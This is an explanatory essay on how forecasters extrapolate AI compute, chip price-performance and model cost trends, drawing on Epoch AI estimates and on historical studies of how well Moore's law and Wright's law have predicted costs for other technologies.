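# Extrapolating AI capability and cost trends: the reasoning, the track record and the effect on who acts early

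## What forecasters extrapolate, and how

Trend extrapolation means fitting a line to past data and extending it into the future. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) do this with the speed and price of chips, the computation used to train a model, scores on standard tests, and the price of having a model do a given task. Many of these lines are steep. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Forecasters commonly conclude from such trends that chips and models will keep improving, and that any ability a model has today will keep getting cheaper.

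That conclusion raises three questions: whether the inference is sound, how accurate such forecasts have been, and how believing them affects what people do, especially how early they prepare for the risks of AI. The answers depend on which quantity the forecaster has extrapolated, because one price of AI can fall in a month when another does not.

### Straight lines and doubling times

A quantity that starts at y₀ and multiplies by the same factor g every year reaches y₀ × gᵗ after t years. Its logarithm is log y₀ + t × log g, a straight line with slope log g. A constant percentage change therefore plots as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, and any bend in the line is a change in the rate. On an ordinary axis, the same series stays nearly flat for years and then rises steeply, which makes it very hard to see whether growth has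 sped up or slowed.

A footnote in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a long forecast from 2025, gives the usual reason for expecting growth at a constant percentage: growth takes this form when each year's increase is proportional to what is already there, as with investments. In AI, better models would bring in more revenue, which would pay for more chips, which would in turn lead to better models.

Forecasters quote the same growth rate as an annual factor, a doubling time, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. If d is the doubling time in days, the annual factor is 2^(365/d), and d = 365 / log₂(annual factor). For the fivefold annual growth in training computation, log₂ 5 is 2.32, so the doubling time is 365 / 2.32, or 157 days (5.2 months). The same growth is log₁₀ 5, or 0.7, orders of magnitude a year. Falling quantities have a halving time, which is calculated the same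 way. For example, a price that drops to a tenth in a year halves every 110 days.

Real data never sit exactly on the line, so the forecaster takes logarithms of the measurements and finds the straight line that passes closest to them. Epoch AI did this for the computing performance that a dollar of AI chip spending bought in each of the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025. The fitted line showed growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36 to 66 percent, or a doubling time of between 1.4 and 2.3 years. But performance per dollar actually grew by only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who had fitted the line in mid-2024 would have badly underestimated growth in 2025, and one who fitted it to the last six quarters alone would now expect a doubling every year.

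Some AI trends are not exponential. Test scores, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent, so Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to them over time. It includes only models that plausibly held the record when they appeared, and it rescales scores so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect score. The method works best once scores have reached the middle of the range, and there is no trend to extrapolate while every model still scores at chance.

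### Four quantities with similar names

*Hardware price-performance* is how much computing speed one dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts it in FLOP per second per dollar, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation (a single step of arithmetic on decimal numbers) and the dollars are inflation-adjusted. That series uses 32-bit arithmetic so that old and new chips are comparable, although newer chips often have faster, less precise modes. Epoch AI instead adds up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter, allowing for the precision of the arithmetic, and divides by what the buyers paid:

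performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units) / Σ (price × units)

The sums run over the chip models on sale, so chips that attract more spending count for more. Most chips in this series keep a single price throughout, and the series stops at the end of 2025, so it would not show a later rise in the price of an existing chip. The estimate also depends on the definition and period used. Epoch's 2025 forecast used a growth factor of 1.3 a year for chip performance per dollar, while its 2026 dashboard gives 1.49 for the period since 2023. Over five years, these compound to factors of 3.7 and 7.3.

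*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach the same result. It comes from better training methods and model designs, and would continue for a while even if chip production stopped. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, an older version of the dashboard, estimated that algorithmic progress in language models was equivalent to doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Forecasters multiply the computation a developer uses by these gains to get *effective compute*. If a developer uses five times as much computation as last year and its methods need a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fifteenfold.

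*Fixed-capability price* is the lowest price at which a given level of performance can be bought on a given date. Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and thinner profit margins all lower it, so it can fall much faster than the price of computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it fell by a factor of five to ten a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, though estimates vary greatly with the level of performance chosen.

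*Frontier cost* is what it costs to run the most capable current models at their best, and it may not fall. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced tests has required costlier models, so a chart of record scores overstates what a fixed budget can buy. The cost of *training* the leading models is a separate measure, and it has been rising, by 2.5 times a year in Epoch's 2025 forecast and 3.5 times in its 2026 dashboard.

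An AI bill can rise even as the price of a given task falls. In an invented example, an office pays $1 to have a model summarise a document and has 1,000 documents a month, so its monthly bill is $1,000. A year later, the price of a summary of the same quality has fallen by 90 percent, to 10 cents, and the 1,000 summaries cost $100. By then a new model can review contracts, which no model could do before. It works through many more steps and costs $12 a contract. The office uses it for 200 contracts a month, which adds $2,400. The monthly bill is now $2,500, and the average cost per task has risen from $1 to about $2.08.

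The office's accountant and the economist who tracks fixed-capability prices are both right, because they are measuring different things. Something similar may be happening across the industry. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla reported in a May 2026 newsletter, listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, that demand for tokens (the pieces of text in which sellers bill model use) appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

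### The standard argument

Most extrapolations of AI progress rest on the same reasoning, whether or not the forecaster spells it out:

1. The trend has held for years.
2. Its causes (investment, chip design and research) are still at work.
3. No known limit binds before the forecast date.
4. So the trend will continue to that date.

This argument is inductive, so its conclusion can be false even if all its premises are true. Careful forecasters therefore call the result a baseline, meaning the forecast they keep until someone gives a specific reason to depart from it. Epoch AI adopts almost exactly this rule in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned but whose views are Epoch's own. It then looks for such reasons in investment, data, hardware and energy.

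Epoch's forecast starts from training computation, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth continues, the largest training run in 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the leading models of 2025. The biggest computing cluster of 2020, which performed about 10¹⁸ operations a second, would have needed more than 3,000 years for such a run. In support of the method, Epoch notes that anyone extending the trend as it stood in 2020 could have predicted the size of the largest run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

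Most of the growth in training compute has come from using more chips at once, with smaller contributions from longer training runs and better chips. If a dollar buys only 1.3 times as much computing each year while training runs grow four- or fivefold, the trend mainly reflects rising spending rather than a law of engineering, and it lasts as long as investors are willing to fund it. Epoch treats that willingness as a key uncertainty. Its case for optimism is that AI companies' revenues had lately been growing two- to threefold a year and at that pace would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to justify the clusters the trend requires.

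The forecast that investment will continue and the forecast that models will improve each depend on the other. This circularity is not a fallacy, since feedback of this kind produces exponential growth, but it does mean that the premises do not support the conclusion independently. A disappointing generation of models would weaken the trends in revenue, spending and computation together.

### The search for limits

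Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., August 2024) contains the fullest numerical analysis of the claim that no limit will constrain scaling before 2030. For each possible physical limit, it estimates how much supply one developer could obtain by 2030 and the largest training run that supply would allow. Continuing the trend to 2030 would require a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

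| Possible limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays in each training step) | current chip set-ups | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

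They concluded that a run of the required size was likely feasible, and that power would bind first, followed by chips.

The power estimate shows how such a check works. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and supporting equipment, that is 27 megawatts. The trend implies a training run 5,000 times larger in 2030. But Sevilla and colleagues expected chips to become four times as power-efficient by then, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and training runs to last three times as long, which would cut the power needed to a third. Together these reduce the requirement by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need roughly 200 times the power of the Llama run, or about 6 gigawatts, compared with some 20 gigawatts for all United States data centres when they made the estimate.

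Every factor in that calculation is an extrapolation, and at least one looks doubtful. By 2025 Epoch AI thought that training runs might stop getting longer, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Without the threefold lengthening, the same calculation gives about 17 gigawatts. The 2025 report extends the growth in power use directly and gets about 10 gigawatts. It describes supplying that much power as a serious organisational problem, though one that developers could ease by spreading a run over several sites and by building off-grid solar, battery and gas capacity.

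The low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data all fall below the 2 × 10²⁹ that the trend requires, so "no known limit binds" applies to the central estimates and not to the worst case. At fourfold annual growth, however, the trend passes 2 × 10²⁸ only about twenty months before it reaches 2 × 10²⁹, so a limit ten times tighter than expected would slow growth less than two years early. Even large errors about a limit therefore shift the date by relatively little, which supports extrapolating over a horizon of five years or so.

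The case that there will be enough training data is weaker. Developers could use up the public stock of human-written text before 2030, and Epoch relies on images, video and synthetic data (text that models generate for training other models) to fill the gap. In 2025, Epoch was still unsure whether synthetic data helps broadly or only in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Engineering advances also have to arrive on time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* examines runs beyond 10²⁸ FLOP and finds limits on moving data within and between chips that developers cannot overcome without fundamentally better connections or more efficient training algorithms.

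Besides physical limits, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, the short version of the 2025 report, considers whether developers might turn to more efficient algorithms instead of more computation, or move their chips from training to inference (running models that are already trained). Epoch doubts that either change would break the trend. Algorithms have been improving all along while computation grew, and better training makes each hour of inference more valuable, which is a reason to expand both.

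### From computation to ability

Even if computation grows exactly as forecast, the forecaster still has to infer from it what models will be able to do, and that inference is less certain. Epoch AI reports that, across many models, training computation accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions (an R² of 0.45). Epoch therefore claims only that once models have begun to improve at a task, more computation usually brings further improvement. It does not claim to predict when models will begin to improve at tasks they cannot yet do, or when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task.

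The computation used in training also cannot keep outgrowing the supply of chips indefinitely. In the 2025 report, the installed stock of leading AI chips grows 2.3-fold a year, while the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold. Both rates can hold for some time because a leading run occupies only about 2.5 percent of the stock while it is under way. But if runs do not get longer, that share must rise by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 every year and reaches 100 percent after roughly five to seven years, so one of the two growth rates has to change by the early 2030s.

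Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Edelman, its head of data, discussed their straight-line extrapolations in a podcast recorded in 2025. One of them expected growth in training computation to slow within about two years, from fivefold a year towards 2.5 or 3 times, as training runs stopped getting longer. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies computation by 3,125, while threefold growth multiplies it by 243. One of the speakers conceded that the forecasting fails by 2040.

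## Why technology costs fall, and how predictable the fall has been

People expect AI to keep getting cheaper partly because other technologies have. Transistors, hard disks, solar panels and dozens of industrial chemicals each became cheaper at a fairly steady percentage rate for years or decades. Researchers have offered several explanations and tested how well someone in the past could have forecast costs by extending the trend.

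### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

B is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of decline. Only t changes, so under this law the cost falls at the same rate however much anyone invests or builds.

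Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, had proposed a different formula in 1936. He found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. The names "Wright's law" and "experience curve" both refer to this pattern:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production (every unit made so far), B is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how strongly cost responds to production. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

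If cumulative production itself grows exponentially, so that x = A × e^(gt), the formulas become indistinguishable. Substituting for x in Wright's law gives

cost = B × (A × e^(gt))^(−w) = (B × A^(−w)) × e^(−wgt)

The bracketed factor at the front of the last expression is a constant, and the rest is Moore's law with m = w × g. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. In an industry that grows this way, nobody can tell from the cost record alone whether time or production caused the fall.

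If cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of production, then 2^(−w) = 0.8 and w is about 0.32. If production doubles every year, g is ln 2, or 0.69, so m is 0.22 and the cost falls by 20 percent a year, reaching 11 percent of its starting level after ten years. If production doubles every two years instead, g and m are half as large and the cost falls by 10.6 percent a year, reaching 33 percent of its starting level after ten years. Slower growth therefore leaves the product three times as expensive at the end of the decade, even though the link between production and cost is the same.

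The laws give different forecasts once output growth changes. Suppose the industry in the example has doubled its output every year, and output then stays flat. After many annual doublings, the total ever produced is about twice the latest year's output. At constant output, that total therefore takes two years to double, another four to double again, and another eight after that. Under Wright's law, cost falls by 20 percent with each of these doublings, whereas under Moore's law it keeps falling by 20 percent every year.

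Some of the link between production and cost may run from cost to production, because lower prices attract more buyers. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this problem in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* but set it aside. The Second World War provides a partial test, because governments ordered vast quantities of equipment for reasons unrelated to any fall in its price. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), a study of wartime production indicates that stimulating demand brings prices down, but that Wright's law and a plain exponential trend predicted costs about equally well. Production therefore probably causes at least part of the fall in costs, though accounting for it did not improve forecasts much.

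### What pushes costs down

Most people who use Wright's law are thinking of learning by doing, in which a workforce learns to make units faster and with less waste as it makes more of them. In chip-making, much of this learning raises the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work.

Economies of scale lower costs separately from learning. A bigger factory spreads its fixed costs over more units and can use specialised machines that would stand idle in a small one. These savings depend on how much a company makes this year, while learning depends on its total output so far. So a company that loses half its orders loses the benefits of scale but keeps most of what it has learned.

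Growing sales also encourage research. In a 2000 study of a large chemical producer, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen argued that experience reduced costs mainly in this indirect way. As output grew, the company expected to sell more in future, which made it worth spending more on research into cheaper processes. If they are right, cumulative production predicts costs without directly causing them to fall, and a company's costs would stop falling if it expected its market to shrink, however much it had already produced.

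The chip industry also had to coordinate its suppliers. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software at about the same time, and no supplier wants to be ready years before the others. In the early 1990s the American industry began publishing a shared roadmap, which later became international, of what each part of the process had to achieve and by when. Suppliers invested to meet those dates, and chip makers assumed that their rivals would meet them too. Moore's law thus became a plan as well as a forecast, which may help explain why it held so steadily.

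Any single method tends to improve along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a physical limit. Long trends continue because new methods replace exhausted ones, as when computers went from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Successive S-curves can look like one straight line on a logarithmic chart. The trend can therefore continue after today's method reaches its limit, but a long straight line does not show that a replacement will be ready by then.

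### What it takes to keep a trend going

For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor improved almost everything about it. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in proportion, the transistor takes up half the area, uses half the power and switches about 1.4 times as fast. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors without getting hotter.

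This pattern, Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage without too much current leaking through transistors that were switched off. Transistors kept shrinking, but processor clock speeds stalled at a few gigahertz. Designers turned to chips that do many calculations in parallel, including the graphics processors that AI developers now use. Extending the clock speed trend in 2003 would have given a badly wrong forecast for 2010, while extending the trend in the number of transistors on a chip would have worked well.

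Each generation of chips has also required a more expensive factory. A leading factory now costs well over ten billion dollars, and only a handful of companies can still build one. Denser chips are cheaper per transistor only if density rises faster than the cost of processing a wafer. If a new process fits twice as many transistors on a wafer that costs 40 percent more to make, each transistor costs 30 percent less. If the wafer costs twice as much, each transistor costs the same as before, although the chip is better.

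The research effort has grown as well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a report on an earlier version of the paper, says research productivity in semiconductors falls by about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the industry must double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace of improvement. If the number of researchers stopped growing and productivity kept falling, that pace would halve in about a decade.

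Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, questions whether the findings are surprising. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the starting date, so the latest doubling added far more density in absolute terms than the one in the early 1970s, and there is no obvious reason it should take the same number of people. On this view, economists expect each doubling to take the same effort only because exponential growth models are easy to write down.

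That criticism of the baseline is fair, but it does not change the finding about effort. According to the blog Nintil, Bloom and his co-authors start from the optimistic assumption that measures such as Moore's law are still advancing at their usual pace, then calculate how much more effort it takes to sustain them. Nintil also cites a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that extended the finding beyond the United States.

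Extending Moore's law therefore means assuming that research budgets will keep growing. The trend in AI training computation has the same weakness because it depends mainly on rising spending.

### Tests on past technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered cost and production records for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels, each covering between 10 and 39 years. For each year in a record, they fitted a formula to the data up to that point, forecast the costs of the following years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This method, called hindcasting, is a harder test than fitting a curve to a complete record, because a formula with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any past data. One of the six formulas they tried, which combined Moore's law with Wright's, fitted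 the known data well but produced such large and erratic forecast errors that they dropped it.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly for the reason Sahal had suggested. In almost every record, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the value of w measured directly from production was close to m divided by g. The test also somewhat favored Wright's law, because it forecasts cost at a given level of production. Using it to forecast cost in a given year requires forecasting production first, which adds error.

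Lafond and colleagues later compared the laws on 51 products with a different statistical model and again found that they forecast about equally well. They also worked out when Wright's law should forecast better. If production grows at a steady rate, the data give little basis for separating the effect of production from the effect of time. A forecaster can estimate w precisely only if production growth has varied a good deal, and in most industries it had not. Alberth's earlier comparison, in 2008, had found the experience curve vastly superior. But Funk and Magee reported in 2015 that some technologies had improved a great deal before anyone produced them in quantity, which is hard to explain through learning by doing.

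The 62 records also give some evidence about why costs fall. A formula based only on annual production, which assumes that economies of scale explain the whole decline, forecast less well over short horizons than formulas based on cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues conclude that learning contributes as well as scale. But the annual formula was not much worse, so scale seems to matter a lot. The test is fairly weak because annual production rarely fell by much in their data, and a large fall is what would distinguish the two effects.

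Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to make the forecasts. Some of the best forecasts were for ordinary products such as beer, sodium and refined sugar.

For all the formulas, the errors were large even at short horizons and grew steadily after that. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 a year. For example, using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error was thus a factor of two after eleven years and about five after twenty-one.

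The 2020 forecast can be roughly checked against the price of electricity from large solar plants. These plants produced electricity at about two-thirds of the cost of home systems, so the forecast implies about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for them. A chart by Max Roser in Agora Energiewende's *The price of electricity from new power plants* shows the price from new solar plants falling from $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009 to $40 in 2019, or 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The match is so close that it must be partly luck, especially as the two sources may define costs slightly differently, but the trend correctly pointed to a large fall.

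### How fast forecast errors grow

When a forecaster fits a straight line to past costs, the forecast starts from the line. If the latest cost happens to lie well above it, the forecast for next year drops straight back to the trend, as if the gap were a temporary accident. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest cost instead. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

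y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks are random, with a standard deviation of K. Nothing in the model pulls the cost back to an old trend line after a bad year, so shocks accumulate. To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster adds h times the estimated drift to the latest value. The expected squared error of this forecast is

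K² × (h + h²/N)

where N is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The term h comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The term h²/N comes from getting the drift wrong, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year, so its squared effect grows with the square of the horizon. When the horizon is as long as the record, the two terms are equal. Beyond that, the forecaster's ignorance of the true trend matters more than future surprises.

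The drift and the size of the shocks vary enormously between technologies, as some of the records in their data show:

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | Size of shocks (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
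| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −4% | 0.05 |
| Milk (United States) | 79 | −2% | 0.02 |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | 0.07 |

Technologies that improve faster tend to do so less steadily. Across the 53 improving technologies, K was on average about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond had no theoretical reason to expect this. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

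They tested the formula by hindcasting, using only five yearly changes for each forecast, and produced 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The likely cause is that shocks are correlated, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Adding a single correlation parameter, the same for every technology, made the model fit the errors at nearly all horizons. But they chose its value, 0.63, to match those errors. Averaging estimates from the individual technologies gave only 0.25, which was inconsistent with the data, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

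Longer records gave better forecasts, up to sixteen yearly changes, the most that could be tested properly. This suggests that drift is fairly stable and that old data are worth keeping. Beyond about eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though there were far fewer data at that range.

The formula gives a forecast for solar module costs in 2030 that can soon be checked. A module cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. After 17 years at that drift, the central forecast is about 15 cents. The bracket in the error formula is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8, so the standard deviation is 0.15 × √25.8 = 0.76, a factor of 2.1 either way. Allowing for correlated shocks widens this to a factor of 2.8, which gives a one-standard-deviation range of about 5 to 42 cents. It also gives a roughly 5 percent chance that modules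 will cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

### Experts compared with formulas

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, who had given ranges of likely costs in structured interviews and surveys. The others came from four statistical models based on either Wright's law or Moore's law, which the researchers ran as if they were forecasting from various past years.

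The models forecast costs more accurately than the experts did. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by CMCC, a research centre that took part. But no forecast reached more than ten years ahead, and the technologies were few and closely related. The researchers warn against concluding that models generally outperform experts.

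Both methods were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts were higher than the costs in 2019. Meng and her co-authors think that government policies and social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so the past rate of decline no longer applied. *Are we too pessimistic*, by Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues, reviewed more than 40 studies and 150 scenarios for solar, wind and batteries and found that the projections had improved but were still too high. Most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to costs already achieved.

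In Farmer and Lafond's much wider set of technologies, long-range forecasts tended to put costs too low, so it is not a general rule that technology gets cheaper faster than people expect. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three.

Experts also tend to be overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that actual costs and performance fall outside experts' ranges too often. Social pressure may contribute. Gambhir, who has studied methods of forecasting energy costs, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80 percent fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast.

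When a technology is too new to have a cost record to extrapolate, forecasters may have only expert judgement to rely on. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a way to make better use of that judgement. In 2024, Sievert and co-authors asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customising they needed, rather than what the technology would cost in future. They then assigned it the rates of cost decline seen in similar technologies. When they checked the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

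### Costs that did not fall

Nuclear power is the standard counterexample. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, within two years of the first practical use of solar cells. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has generally risen by a factor of two or three since then, while the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Roser's chart shows that electricity from new nuclear plants became 26 percent more expensive between 2009 and 2019, while electricity from new solar plants became 89 percent cheaper.

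In the 1970s, nuclear power expanded about as fast as solar power, wind power and batteries have more recently, so on a simple reading of Wright's law its cost should have fallen steeply. It rose instead, partly because of demands for safer plants, so a kilowatt-hour from a later reactor was in a sense a different product. Another likely reason is that engineers build reactors one at a time, on site, with many changes between them, while solar factories make millions of identical panels. Meng and colleagues' statistical forecasts of costs in 2030 fit this explanation, since they were lower for modular technologies and higher for less modular ones.

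A total cost will eventually stop falling if a large part of it never falls. Electricity from coal is an example. After inflation, the price of coal is about what it was in 1890, and over 150 years it has only moved up and down within a factor of about three. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of electricity from coal, so even very cheap power stations could not bring the total below the cost of the fuel.

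Even a reliable downward trend in costs can reverse temporarily. Nagy and colleagues noted that solar costs had recently risen because materials had become more expensive, and that the industry expected the rise to be brief, which it was. Solar prices rose slightly again in 2021, when polysilicon became scarce. AI chips and memory became more expensive in 2026, and nobody can tell from the prices alone whether this is another temporary rise or a change in the trend.

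Breaks in a trend can also be favourable. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) fits an experience curve to the cost of launching payloads into orbit and finds that, from about 2010, the cost fell faster with each doubling of payload. Its central scenario has the cost falling to $300 per kilogram in 2040, from about $3,800 today. A forecaster in 2009 could not have seen that break in the data.

### What carries over to AI

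This history applies best to AI chips, because they belong to a family of hardware whose costs have fallen for decades. It applies less well to the prices of AI models, which have records only a few years long. With records that short, the error formula gives very wide ranges even if the trend is real.

Epoch AI's trend for AI chips is 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, or a factor of 7.3 over five years. Its three years of data contain at most three yearly changes, too few to measure K, so it makes sense to borrow a value from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a K of about 0.32 for a rate of improvement this high. For a forecast five years ahead (h = 5) based on three yearly changes (N = 3), the standard deviation is 0.32 × √13.3, or about 1.2, which is a factor of 3.3 either way. Performance per dollar would therefore rise by a factor of between about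 2 and 24, within one standard deviation. Twenty years of data showing the same trend would narrow that range to between about 3 and 17.

Compounding Epoch's own 90 percent interval for the growth rate, 36 to 66 percent a year, gives a range of only 4.7 to 12.6. This range is narrower because the interval describes how closely the data fix the slope of the past line, assuming that departures from the line are temporary, and leaves out what might happen next. Measuring the series quarterly instead of yearly does not make the estimated drift more reliable either. In the random-walk model, that estimate depends only on the first and last points, so only a longer record improves it.

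AI products also change too quickly for the usual methods. Nagy and his co-authors accepted a technology only if its unit stayed the same for at least ten years, but conceded that a modern transistor may still differ a lot from an early one. A token from a 2026 model is hardly the same product as one from a 2023 model. Tracking the price of a fixed ability avoids this problem, but each level of ability then has only a short price series, which may end when nobody wants that level any more.

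Using Wright's law also requires choosing x. For AI it could be tokens sold, chips installed or total computation used for training. These grow at different rates, so the choice affects the forecast. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which studies equipment for making hydrogen, shows that different reasonable assumptions about whether experience with one product or in one region lowers costs in others lead to substantially different cost forecasts, even when the learning rate is the same.

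Selection also limits what can be concluded from these forecasts. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen. That suited a study of improving technologies, but it means the forecast errors describe how trends continue once they are established. They are little help in estimating how often a new technology develops a trend at all. Data sets like this also leave out products that failed before anyone had kept ten years of records. Identifying successful technologies in advance is much harder than extrapolating their trends. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* concludes that the breakthrough technologies MIT's *Technology Review* picked over the years were poor forecasts.

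AI has passed the first of these hurdles, since its costs have already fallen for several years. But it has not been through a period when investment stopped growing, and neither had most of the industries in the back-tests. If spending on AI levels off, Moore's law and Wright's law will give different forecasts, and the historical records contain too few such periods to show which is more accurate.

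## Price records: AI chips and memory

Between 2016 and 2025, each new generation of AI chips cost more than the last but did far more work per dollar. In 2026, chips already on sale became more expensive to buy and to rent, and memory prices rose even faster. The apparent size of this reversal depends on which price a series tracks and which month it starts in.

### A decade of cheaper computing

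In August 2026, Venkat Somala of Epoch AI published the estimate of 49 percent growth a year, which covers 24 chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Newer chips gain speed partly by using fewer bits per number, so Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by its bits per number. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits per number therefore gets the same score.

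Most of these chips have no single list price, so Epoch estimates what buyers were paying when each chip began to ship in volume, using reported deals, order values and executives' statements. Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturers, which makes these chips look very cheap. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300, partly because the prices of Nvidia's chips include its profit margin.

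On this measure, a dollar at 2025 prices bought 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. Those endpoints imply growth of only 40 percent a year. The fitted line is steeper because the first quarter of 2023 lies well above it. The H100 had barely begun to sell then, and chips that offered more performance per dollar made up nearly a third of spending. The random-walk model estimates the drift from the endpoints, so a forecaster using it should start from 40 percent.

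A longer comparison supports the higher figure. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016 and performs roughly 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over the nine years between the chips, that is also a gain of 49 percent a year. But these are two chips from one company, and another pair could give a very different rate.

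Other series give figures closer to 30 percent. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32 percent a year. Some of the variation comes from number formats, because the 32-bit series from Our World in Data leaves out the gains from shorter formats.

Counting raw operations in each chip's fastest format has the opposite effect. According to Epoch's overview, the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as the P100 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, a gain of 60 percent a year. Judging by the chips' published specifications, this compares 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the P100. Adjusting for the shorter numbers would halve the factor to about 8.5, or 43 percent a year. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch sees little or no room to shrink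 them further, so growth in raw operations will probably slow for that reason alone.

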